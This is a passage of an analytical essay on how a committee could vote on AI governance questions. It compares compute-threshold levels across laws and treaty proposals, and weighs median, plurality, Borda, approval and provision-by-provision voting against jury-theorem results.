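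The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It is a proxy for what the AI Act calls "high impact capabilities" (ai-act-law.eu), which are harder to measure than computation. The July 2026 amendments kept the duties for models above the threshold, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

American measures, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, use a threshold of 10²⁶. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Executive Order 14110 also required developers to report models above that level until the US government revoked the order.

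*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If these are right, the European threshold of 10²⁵ covers both models and the American threshold of 10²⁶ covers neither.

Treaty proposals need a different justification, because most of them would ban some training altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore need a threshold low enough that nobody could build superintelligence below it. The paper compares the thresholds in four proposals from 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets the lowest threshold for a ban. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues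 proposed a ban at the European threshold, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, proposed bans at higher thresholds, with licensing below them.

| Law or proposal | Duties, monitoring or licensing above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | – |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | – |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
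| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The same person can sensibly favor 10²⁵ for a license and 10²⁷ for a ban, as Aguirre does. The committee therefore has to settle what happens above the threshold before it votes on the number. Otherwise a vote for 10²⁷ could come from a member who wants a strict ban or from one who wants a notification rule that covers very few models.

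### Why the right level changes

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. In February, the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

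Raising the threshold because too many models will pass it makes sense if the purpose is to pick out the few most advanced models at any time. If the purpose is to catch every model with some fixed dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A threshold that is right today will be ten times too high in about 25 months at the slow rate, and in less than seven months at the fast rate.

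Over three years, the slow rate reduces the computation needed by a factor of 27 and the fast rate by a factor of 216,000. These results differ by nearly four powers of ten, which is about the range of thresholds on the committee's ballot. Two members who agree about which abilities are dangerous could therefore vote for thresholds at opposite ends of that range if they expect different rates.

A single rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many improvements in training only help at large scale, so developers of the largest models gain far more from them than developers of small ones. If so, a low threshold might go out of date more slowly than the fastest estimates imply. The paper adds that limits on computation could slow the discovery of better algorithms, so a treaty with a low cap might also slow the progress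 that makes it necessary to keep lowering the cap.

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each question or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* points out that neither the AI Act nor the former executive order attaches any duty to this later computation, known as inference. In its example, an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference. Developers can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, expanding an existing one or reusing parts of existing models.

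*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a broader objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". A regulator can update the threshold regularly, but this works only if a suitable threshold exists at any given time.

Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten judged that inspectors could mostly find facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as long as nobody was trying to conceal them. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect, and one with 100 such chips fits in a shipping container. The safest threshold for a treaty may therefore be too low for anyone to verify.

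### Incredible truths

Although one of the five levels is right, none may get even a third of the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of difficulty the problem of incredible truths. The more exact a claim is, the less likely people are to believe it when it is true. For example, people can easily recognize that global temperature will rise, but even if it will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, that is hard to recognize, because the evidence fits 2.2 and 2.4 nearly as well.

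Suppose a committee member estimates the right threshold with an error that, measured in powers of ten, is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If each option covers a whole power of ten and the right threshold is in the middle of its option, she picks that option with probability 0.38. If each option covers a tenth of a power, the probability falls to 0.04, even though her estimate is just as accurate.

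If a large group voted yes or no on each level, it would almost certainly reject all of them, including the right one. When the answer to "Is this the right tenth of a power?" is yes, she says yes only 4 per cent of the time. Her overall accuracy would still be high, because with about 40 levels, someone who always said no would be right more than 97 per cent of the time.

Plurality voting is better, because in this example the right option is a little more popular than its neighbors. But with the finer options, its lead over each neighbor is only 0.02 percentage points. For 95 per cent confidence, a group needs about 120 voters to find the right whole power of ten and nearly 8 million to find the right tenth of a power, according to the formula for the number of voters, allowing for two equally close rivals.

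Coarse options are therefore easier to judge, and they may not lose much accuracy. *The wisdom of collective grading* (Lyon and Morreau, 2017) simulated expert panels that had to pick the most probable of several events. Panels whose members gave exact probabilities did only slightly better than panels whose members used labels such as "tossup". The experts were simulated and the task was different from choosing a threshold, so this is only modest support for a ballot in whole powers of ten.

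### The median vote

Suppose that 10²⁵ is the right level and that members vote with these probabilities.

| Level | Votes for this level | Votes for this level or a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 12% | 12% |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 30% |
| 10²⁵ (correct) | 24% | 54% |
| 10²⁶ | 18% | 72% |
| 10²⁷ | 28% | 100% |

In a large group, 10²⁷ wins under plurality rule with 28 per cent of the vote. That threshold is two steps too high and would miss every dangerous model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The competence condition fails because members are more likely to choose 10²⁷ than the correct level, 10²⁵.

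The committee could instead list the votes from lowest to highest and take the median, which is the 51st of the 101 votes. If the votes match the table, about 30 members choose a level below 10²⁵ and about 55 choose 10²⁵ or less, so the median is 10²⁵.

*Democracy without Enlightenment* (Morreau 2020) proves a jury theorem for this method. The paper is about grades such as "good", "fair" and "bad", but the theorem applies to any finite, ordered list of options. It assumes that voters judge independently and that, given the correct answer, they all have the same probability of choosing each option. Each voter's bias, the difference between her chance of going too high and her chance of going too low, must also be smaller than her chance of being exactly right. If this holds whichever option is correct, the median becomes more likely to be right as voters are added in pairs, and its chance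 of being right approaches 1.

When 10²⁵ is correct, members in the table choose too high a level with probability 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46 and too low a level with probability 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. The bias is 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16, which is less than the 0.24 probability of choosing the correct level, so the condition holds.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, state the condition differently. Each voter must be more likely than not to avoid overestimating, and more likely than not to avoid underestimating. Here those probabilities are 0.54 and 0.70. The two versions are equivalent. Let h, l and c be the probabilities of going too high, going too low and being exactly right. Since h + l + c = 1, l + c is above one half exactly when l + c > h, which means h − l < c. Exchanging h and l shows that h + c is above one half exactly when l − h < c.

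The condition makes the median reliable because the median can be too high only if more than half the votes are too high, and too low only if more than half are too low. With probabilities of 0.46 and 0.30, neither mistake is likely to be made by a majority of voters. The next table compares the median's chance of being right with the chance that 10²⁷ gets more votes than 10²⁵.

| Voters | Median is 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ gets more votes than 10²⁵ |
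|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 101 | about 0.79 | about 0.69 |
| 1,001 | about 0.99 | about 0.96 |

When the median of 101 votes is wrong, it is almost always 10²⁶, one step away.

The median also needs far fewer voters in the earlier example of exact options. It needs about 25 voters to find the right whole power with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 120 under plurality rule. To find the right tenth, it needs about 2,400, compared with nearly 8 million. The median needs fewer because it uses the information in every vote about whether the answer is higher or lower, while plurality rule uses only the votes for the leading options.

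For the same reason, a chair has less power over the median. Some of the 28 per cent who chose 10²⁷ might have preferred a higher level. If the chair added 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ to the ballot, and these voters split 12, 9 and 7 per cent across the three levels, 10²⁵ would win a plurality vote with 24 per cent. The median would be 10²⁵ on either ballot, because all 28 per cent would still be voting for levels above it.

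Members can't gain by exaggerating either, as Dietrich and List show for the median in general. If the median is 10²⁶ and a member wants 10²⁴, lowering her vote to 10²³ has no effect, because it is already below the median. The median also appeals to people who care only about fair procedure. In the table, the median is 10²⁵. A majority of 70 per cent vote for at least that level, so they think it is not too high, and a majority of 54 per cent vote for at most that level, so they think it is not too low.

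When several numbers are connected, their medians can be inconsistent. Suppose three members estimate how many training runs the office will handle in a year and how many days of work each run will take. Their estimates are 10 runs of 30 days, 20 runs of 20 days and 30 runs of 5 days, which imply totals of 300, 400 and 150 days. The medians are 20 runs, 20 days per run and 300 days in total, but 20 runs of 20 days take 400 days. Dietrich and List suggest voting on the basic quantities and calculating the rest. The result then depends on which quantities count as basic. These are clear here but may not be in a complicated system such as an economy.

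### Averages

The committee could take the average instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average of many independent estimates approaches the truth if each estimate is correct in expectation, meaning that its high and low errors cancel out on average. This follows from the law of large numbers. The condition is demanding because any imbalance in the sizes of high and low errors pulls the average away from the truth, while the median allows some imbalance between them.

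The average of the powers in the table is 0.12 × 23 + 0.18 × 24 + 0.24 × 25 + 0.18 × 26 + 0.28 × 27 = 25.32, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. This is roughly twice the right level, and adding voters would only make the group's average more likely to fall near it. The committee could round to the nearest listed level and get 10²⁵, but that works only because the bias is small.

Averaging the numbers of operations, not the powers, gives 3 × 10²⁶, which is 30 times too high, because one vote for 10²⁷ counts as much as 10,000 votes for 10²³. Dietrich and List make the same point about earthquakes, whose severity scientists can measure on more than one scale. The median is the same on either scale, since converting powers into operations leaves the votes in the same order. Extreme votes also have little effect on it. If one of 101 members voted for 10³⁵, the average number of operations would rise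 to about 10³³, while the median would move by at most one place in the list.

### When the median is wrong

The best-known success of the median comes from Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The median of about 800 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. But the contestants could look at the ox, many of them knew farm animals, and it was weighed afterwards, whereas members who vote on a compute threshold must judge models that don't exist yet.

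They are therefore likely to rely on the same few forecasts and so err in the same direction. Suppose most have read that the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold each year, when it actually falls much faster. They will mostly vote for levels that are too high. If each votes for the five levels, from lowest to highest, with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30, and 10²⁵ is right, the probability of voting too high is 0.60 and of voting too low is 0.15. The bias is 0.45, well above the 0.25 probability of voting for the right level, so a large group will almost certainly settle on 10²⁶.

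If the committee knew about such a bias, it could correct for it. Dietrich and List discuss rules that take the vote at some other fixed point in the order. In this case, taking the vote a quarter of the way up from the bottom would choose 10²⁵. But in the earlier example, the same rule would choose 10²⁴, which is too low. The committee would need evidence about the direction and size of members' errors, which is as hard to get as evidence that they meet the competence condition.

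The condition is also harder to meet near the ends of the list. If the highest level, 10²⁷, is right, every mistake is too low, so members must be right more than half the time, as Condorcet originally required. The right level could also be missing from the list, in which case the median vote can't be correct.

A worse failure occurs if compute is the wrong measure. Suppose a harmless model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, while a dangerous one took 10²⁴ and gets its abilities from heavy inference. Any threshold low enough to cover the dangerous model also covers the harmless one. The vote would still produce a median, and members might agree closely on it, but it wouldn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

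Members who think compute is the wrong measure have no good way to vote on the threshold's level. No level from 10²³ to 10²⁷ expresses their view, and if they abstain, the median reflects only the views of members who accept the measure. The committee should therefore first vote separately on whether compute should determine which models the rule covers, and vote on the level only if the answer is yes.

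## Other ways to vote on many policies

The median works for choosing a compute threshold because the levels run from low to high. Licensing, a pause and a compute threshold have no such order, but a committee choosing among them can ask members to rank the options or mark every one they approve of, instead of giving only a first choice. It can also split one large question into several small ones.

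### Five rules and 51 voters

List and Goodin compared plurality rule with four rules that use rankings. Under pairwise comparison, an option wins if it beats every other option in a two-way vote. Under the Borda count with three options, each member gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last, and the option with the most points wins. The Hare system drops the option that the fewest members rank first, passes its supporters' votes to their next choice, and repeats this until one option is left. The Coombs system works the same way but drops the option that the most members rank last.

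The plurality theorem gives only the probability that a member puts each option first, so List and Goodin modelled her full ranking as a series of draws from an urn. Suppose 40 per cent of the balls stand for the compute threshold, 30 per cent for licensing and 30 per cent for a pause. The member draws a ball to find her first choice, removes all the balls of that kind and draws again for her second. The probability that she ranks the compute threshold first, licensing second and the pause third is therefore 0.40 × 0.30/0.60 = 0.20.

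The table gives their figures for the probability that the correct option wins outright among 51 voters. Each row lists the correct option's probability first.

| Probabilities of each first choice | Plurality | Pairwise | Borda | Hare | Coombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
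| 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.666 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.338 | 0.348 | 0.360 | 0.369 | 0.372 |

List and Goodin concluded that the rules differ little, so people can choose among them for fairness or simplicity with hardly any loss of accuracy. That seems right for the first two rows but slightly overstated for the third, where plurality rule is more than nine percentage points less accurate than the Borda count. In that row, the Borda count is more accurate with 51 voters than plurality rule is with 71, for which they give 0.726.

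Some of this agreement follows from the urn model. The probability that a member ranks one option above another is the first option's share of the balls for those two options. If 40 per cent of the balls stand for the compute threshold and 30 per cent for licensing, a member prefers the compute threshold with probability 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. So the option that members are most likely to rank first is also more likely than its opponent to win any two-way vote, and it is the least likely to be ranked last. All five rules favor it, and they differ only in how quickly its chance of winning rises as voters are added.

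### When two options are nearly the same

List and Goodin presented plurality voting as one plausible method among many. It is least plausible when a ballot contains two versions of the same policy.

Suppose there are three options: a license with a 90-day deadline for decisions (the correct choice), a license with an 80-day deadline, and notification. Members rank them first with probabilities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.44. Under the urn model, a member who ranks the 90-day license first will rank notification second 63 per cent of the time. In reality she would almost always rank the other license second.

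If all supporters of licensing do this, and notification's supporters divide evenly between the two licenses for second place, 56 per cent of members prefer either license to notification. In a committee of 101, notification wins under plurality rule with probability of about 0.93. Under pairwise comparison, it loses to both licenses with probability of about 0.89. In a very large electorate, the four ranking rules all choose the 90-day license, while plurality rule chooses notification.

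So the choice of voting rule can matter a great deal, most of all in the cases described earlier where plurality rule is weakest. A committee that expects near-identical policies on its ballot has a good reason to collect rankings.

### Borda's count or Condorcet's comparisons

Condorcet also studied choices among three or more options. He assumed that a voter compares each pair of options and gets every comparison right with the same probability p, which is above one half. According to List and Goodin, he expected this assumption to justify pairwise comparison, but found that it did so only when p was high. When p was close to one half, the option most likely to be correct was the Borda winner. He didn't pursue the matter, and some commentators suspect that he didn't want to help Borda, his rival in the French Academy of Sciences.

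*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) restated the argument in modern terms and confirmed that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* (Elkind and Shah) reports that Young's analysis of the single best option seems to contain an error, which Ariel Procaccia and colleagues later corrected. In the corrected version, the option most likely to be best is still a Borda winner when p is near one half. When p is near 1, it is the top option in the Kemeny ranking, which is the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the voters' comparisons. An option that beats every other in two-way votes is at the top of that ranking.

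An example shows why p matters. Suppose the committee ranks three options as follows:

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 members | Compute threshold | Licensing | Pause |
| 50 members | Licensing | Pause | Compute threshold |

The compute threshold beats both licensing and the pause by 51 to 50 in head-to-head votes. But licensing wins the Borda count with 151 points, while the compute threshold gets 102 and the pause 50.

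Suppose one of the six possible orders of the three policies is the true order, and all six were equally likely before the vote. Each of the 101 members made three comparisons, 303 in total. Under Condorcet's assumption, the probability of their votes is proportional to r raised to the number of comparisons that agree with the true order, where r = p/(1 − p).

| True order, best first | Comparisons that agree |
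|---|---|
| Compute threshold, licensing, pause | 203 |
| Licensing, compute threshold, pause | 202 |
| Licensing, pause, compute threshold | 201 |
| Compute threshold, pause, licensing | 102 |

The two orders that put the pause first agree with only 101 and 100 of the members' comparisons. The most likely order puts the compute threshold first, but two orders that are nearly as likely put licensing first. The compute threshold is more likely than licensing to be the best policy if r²⁰³ exceeds r²⁰² + r²⁰¹, or equivalently if r² exceeds r + 1. This happens when r is above 1.618, or p above about 0.62. If members get 55 per cent of comparisons right, licensing is about 1.5 times as likely as the compute threshold to be best. If they get 70 per cent right, the compute threshold is about 1.6 times as likely as licensing to be best.

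The committee rarely knows p. For such cases, Elkind and Shah proposed a rule that returns every option that is most likely to be best for some value of p. In their simulations, it usually returned very few options. Here it would return both the compute threshold and licensing, which reflects the uncertainty about p but leaves the committee to choose between them.

The probability p is also unlikely to be the same for every pair. In the example, all 101 members agree that licensing is better than a pause, while they split almost evenly between licensing and the compute threshold. No single value of p makes both results likely. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* lets the probability vary, but the ranking its rule selects can then change with the probabilities one assumes.

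The result of a Borda count also depends on which options the chair chooses. If the pause weren't on the ballot, the compute threshold would win by 51 to 50. Licensing wins the Borda count because the chair added the pause, which everyone ranks below licensing.

### If ballots record only one choice

Voters can rank policies only if the ballot allows it. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006), Goodin and List considered ballots on which each voter can name only one option. They extended May's theorem from two options to any number and proved that plurality rule is the only rule for such ballots that meets May's four conditions.

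The core of the proof uses two of those conditions, equal treatment of options and a positive response when voters switch to an option. The committee cast 44 votes for the compute threshold, 32 for licensing and 25 for the pause. If some other rule made licensing the winner, equal treatment would require the compute threshold to win when the two totals were exchanged, with 32 votes against 44 for licensing. But the totals would also be exchanged if 12 members switched from the compute threshold to licensing. Since licensing was already winning, a positive response would require it to remain the only winner. These results contradict each other, so no rule that meets both conditions can make licensing the winner of the original vote.

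This defense is procedural, and Goodin and List stressed that it is conditional. They quoted an example by the voting theorist Peter Fishburn, restated here with AI policies in place of his letters. Of 100 voters, 34 rank the pause first, licensing second and the compute threshold third. Another 33 rank licensing first, the compute threshold second and the pause third, and the last 33 rank the compute threshold first, licensing second and the pause third. The pause wins a plurality vote although 66 people rank it last. Goodin and List answered that this is an objection to the ballot, because nobody who sees only the first choices could know that the other 66 people rank the pause last.

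They added that it is easier to change how a few hundred officials count votes than how millions of people cast them. That is a fair point about national elections, but it hardly applies to a committee of 101, whose chair can print a different ballot the same day.

### Approval voting

Under approval voting, each member marks as many options as she likes, and the option with the most marks wins. Goodin and List defended it with an argument like the one for plurality rule. If ballots record approvals, approval voting is the only rule that meets May's conditions and also counts a member's mark for one option the same whatever else she marked. Without that last requirement, a rule that divides each member's vote among the options she marks could also qualify.

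If every supporter of licensing marks both licenses and each mark counts as a full vote, the 90-day and 80-day licenses each get 56 per cent and notification gets 44. If the rule instead split each supporter's vote between the two licenses, each license would get 28 per cent and notification would win.

Under approval voting, if all the supporters of licensing mark both licenses, the two tie and the vote can't show which deadline is better. If few of them do, notification wins. The 90-day license gets 0.30 + 0.26f, where f is the share of licensing supporters who mark both, so it beats notification's 0.44 only if f is above about 54 per cent.

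The economists Laurent Bouton and Micael Castanheira studied a similar problem in 2012. In their model, a majority of voters would agree on one of two options if they all had the same information, but they disagree because their information differs. A minority backs a third option. Bouton and Castanheira looked for equilibria, in which no voter could do better by changing only her own ballot. With approval voting, a large electorate has just one equilibrium, and in it the winner is the option a fully informed majority would choose. Plurality voting and two-round elections don't guarantee this. The result for approval voting also holds if some majority voters would disagree even with full information, as long as there aren't too many of them.

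This is a stronger recommendation than Goodin and List's because it concerns correct results. But it assumes that voters work out the best response to everyone else's ballot. Committee members who simply mark what they like may fall on the wrong side of 54 per cent.

### Strategic voting

List and Goodin warned that strategic voting might be a much greater risk with many options than with two, and that some voting rules might be more vulnerable to it than others. Goodin and List wrote that every reasonable rule for three or more options sometimes gives voters a reason to cast a ballot that doesn't match their opinion.

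Under plurality rule, voters are tempted to choose whichever of the two likeliest winners they think is better. This can undo vote splitting. If the 26 per cent who prefer the 80-day license expect it to lose, they can vote for the 90-day license, which then beats notification by 56 to 44. Something like this may happen in large elections. Goodin and List mention the 2003 vote to replace the governor of California, in which five of the 135 candidates got 98 per cent of the votes.

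Strategic voting can also do damage. Suppose a pause is the correct policy and most members think so, but each has read that it has no chance. If they all vote for licensing instead, the pause loses because they expected it to lose, and its low total then seems to confirm what they had read.

Under the Borda count, members can gain by ranking a strong rival to their preferred policy last. In the example with 51 and 50 members, licensing wins by 151 points to 102. If the 51 supporters of the compute threshold move licensing from second place to last, the compute threshold gets 102 points, the pause 101 and licensing 100. Their policy wins, but only one point ahead of the pause, which all 101 members consider worse than licensing.

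In a model by Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg, even a member who wants only the correct result may have reason to vote against her own evidence. Suppose each member sees one piece of evidence, which points either to danger or to safety. It points to danger with probability 0.2 if notification is the correct policy, 0.5 if licensing is and 0.8 if stopping is. If every member who saw danger voted to stop and the rest voted to notify, licensing could never win, even if it were the correct policy.

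Chierichetti and Kleinberg's method avoids this problem by having members randomize their votes. In this example, each member votes for licensing with probability 0.394 regardless of her evidence, and otherwise follows it.

| Correct policy | Votes to notify | Votes to license | Votes to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.121 |
| License | 0.303 | 0.394 | 0.303 |
| Stop | 0.121 | 0.394 | 0.485 |

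The members now meet the competence condition in every row, and about 300 of them would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. But they must all know the three probabilities and agree on the method beforehand, which is difficult for people who are voting because they disagree.

### Long menus

Chierichetti and Kleinberg's lower bound on the number of voters also depends on η, the risk of error that the group will accept. If ε is the smallest difference between two options in the probability of a given piece of evidence (0.3 in the example), plurality voting on some menus of n options needs a number of voters that is at least a constant multiple of

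n³ × (1/ε²) × log(1/η).

The risk of error has the least effect on the number of voters needed. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent only doubles that number.

The number of options matters more than the cube suggests. The n different probabilities have to fit between 0 and 1, so ε can't be larger than 1/(n − 1), and the number of voters needed on such menus grows at least as fast as n⁵. Doubling the number of options can therefore multiply the voters needed by 32. Informally, the best method spreads the votes over most of the options, so the correct one gets only about 1/n of them. Its lead over its nearest neighbors is only about 1/n² of its own votes. To detect a lead that small, it needs about n⁴ votes, which takes about n⁵ voters in all.

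Cumulative voting, in which each voter divides one vote among the options in any proportions, avoids most of this problem. When the evidence has two possible values, the number of voters needed grows only with 1/ε² and log(1/η). Doubling the number of options then multiplies the number of voters needed by about four, only because the options are closer together.

### A thousand packages

AI bills have many provisions. Suppose the committee can accept or reject each of ten, such as a license for large training runs, a duty to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible packages. For simplicity, suppose each member is right about each provision with probability 0.6 and that her judgments on the ten are independent.

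If the ballot lists all 1,024 packages, a member votes for the right one with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.60 per cent. Ten other packages differ from it in one provision, and she votes for each of these with probability 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or 0.40 per cent. She therefore meets the competence condition, so a large enough electorate would almost certainly choose the right package. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 6,700 voters are needed for the right package to beat a given one of these ten rivals with 95 per cent probability. For it to beat all ten, about 16,500 are needed if the 5 per cent risk is divided equally among them. In a committee of 101, there is a 54 per cent chance that nobody votes for the right package.

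The committee could instead vote on each provision separately. By List and Goodin's figures, a majority of 101 such members is right about any one provision with probability 0.979. It gets all ten right with probability about 0.81, and 9.8 right on average. The same members with the same opinions do far better this way because every member contributes to every decision. When they vote on packages, a member who is right about nine of the ten provisions votes for a wrong package, which competes with the right one.

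The 0.81 depends on members' judgments on different provisions being independent, but the average of 9.8 doesn't. Members who trust the same party or expert on all ten provisions will tend to be right or wrong about several at once.

Legislators often cast a single yes-or-no vote on a whole bill. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, compared voting separately on five true propositions with voting once on the whole set. If each of 10,005 voters is right on each proposition with probability 0.51, separate majorities accept all five with probability 0.89. A single vote almost never accepts the set, because each voter believes all five propositions with probability 0.51⁵, or about 0.035.

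This comparison is unfair to whole-bill votes in one respect. A legislator who dislikes one provision may still vote for the bill because she thinks the whole is better than the present law. Members who vote on that basis may well be right more than half the time. But the committee learns only whether the bill is better than the present law, not which of its ten provisions it should include.

### Provisions that work only together

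Voting on each provision separately assumes that whether one provision is right doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the committee is voting on a license requirement and on funding for an office to decide applications. Both together are worth 10 points, and the present law is worth 5. A license requirement without an office is worth 0, since applications would pile up unread, and an office without a license requirement is worth 4.

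| Bloc | Favorite package | Vote on licenses | Vote on the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members | Both | yes | yes |
| 30 members | Licenses, handled by existing staff | yes | no |
| 31 members | Neither | no | no |

If the committee holds the two votes at the same time, the license requirement passes by 70 to 31 and the office fails by 61 to 40. The committee adopts a license requirement without an office, which is the worst of the four packages and was wanted by only 30 members. The 31 who wanted neither had no reason to fund an office that would have nothing to do without licenses, so their votes against it don't show whether they thought a licensing system needs one.

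Voting in sequence can help. If licenses pass first, the 31 opponents will probably prefer an office that can process the applications to leaving them unread, and the office then passes by 71 to 30. But if the committee votes on the office first, the office fails by 61 to 40. The 40 members who wanted both then vote against licenses, which fail by 71 to 30. As in the earlier cycle, the result depends on the order the chair chooses.

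In a plurality vote on the four packages, the package with both provisions would win with 40 votes, and the chair would have no sequence of votes to arrange. So a sensible compromise is to combine the provisions that depend on one another into one menu and vote separately on the rest. With two linked provisions out of ten, the committee would hold one vote among four packages and eight yes-or-no votes. If members are right about each linked provision with probability 0.6, the right package gets 36 per cent of the votes and its nearest rivals get 24 per cent each, so about 110 voters are enough to give it a 95 per cent chance of beating a given one of those rivals.

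Members have to agree on which provisions depend on one another before they can draw up such a ballot. A member who thinks existing staff could handle the applications won't see a link between the license requirement and the office.

### Extra votes for what a member knows best

A member who has run a safety laboratory may be an excellent judge of testing rules but a poor judge of whistleblower law. Separate majority votes still give her one vote on each. Bradley and Thompson proposed giving all members as many votes as there are questions and letting them divide those votes as they like, including putting them all on one question.

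In one simulation, groups voted on five propositions. Each voter's probability of being right was 0.86 on her best proposition and 0.70, 0.49, 0.28 and 0.12 on the others, an average of 0.49. Voters differed in which proposition was their best. In one version, each voter cast three of her five votes on her best proposition and two on her second best. The average vote was then right with probability 0.79, although voters' average accuracy across all five propositions was still below one half.

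| Rule | 15 voters, one proposition right | 15 voters, all five right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Multiple votes, placed on the best two subjects | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Majority of the most competent fifth on each subject | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Votes weighted by each voter's true competence | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With 105 voters, the last three rules were almost always right, while the simple majority was right on a given proposition only 40 per cent of the time. Weighted votes did best, but somebody has to decide who is competent, and some people lose their say. With multiple votes, everyone gets the same number of votes and chooses where to use them.

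The gain depends on members knowing which subjects they are better at. Bradley and Thompson cited evidence that, in several fields, people's opinions of their own ability correlate at least roughly with their actual ability. If the simulated voters had put three votes on their worst subject and two on the next worst, the average vote would have been right less than 19 per cent of the time. The simulation also assumes that every voter has a subject on which she is right 86 per cent of the time, but some members of a committee that has just begun to study AI may have no such subject.

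The rule also assumes that members care only about getting the right answers. If ten provisions are on the ballot and each member has ten votes, ten members can put all their votes against one provision and outvote the other 91 by 100 to 91, if those members each cast one vote for it. The count is the same whether the ten are the only members who understand the provision or represent the companies it would regulate. If the chair limited each member to three votes on any one provision, it would take 26 members to do the same.
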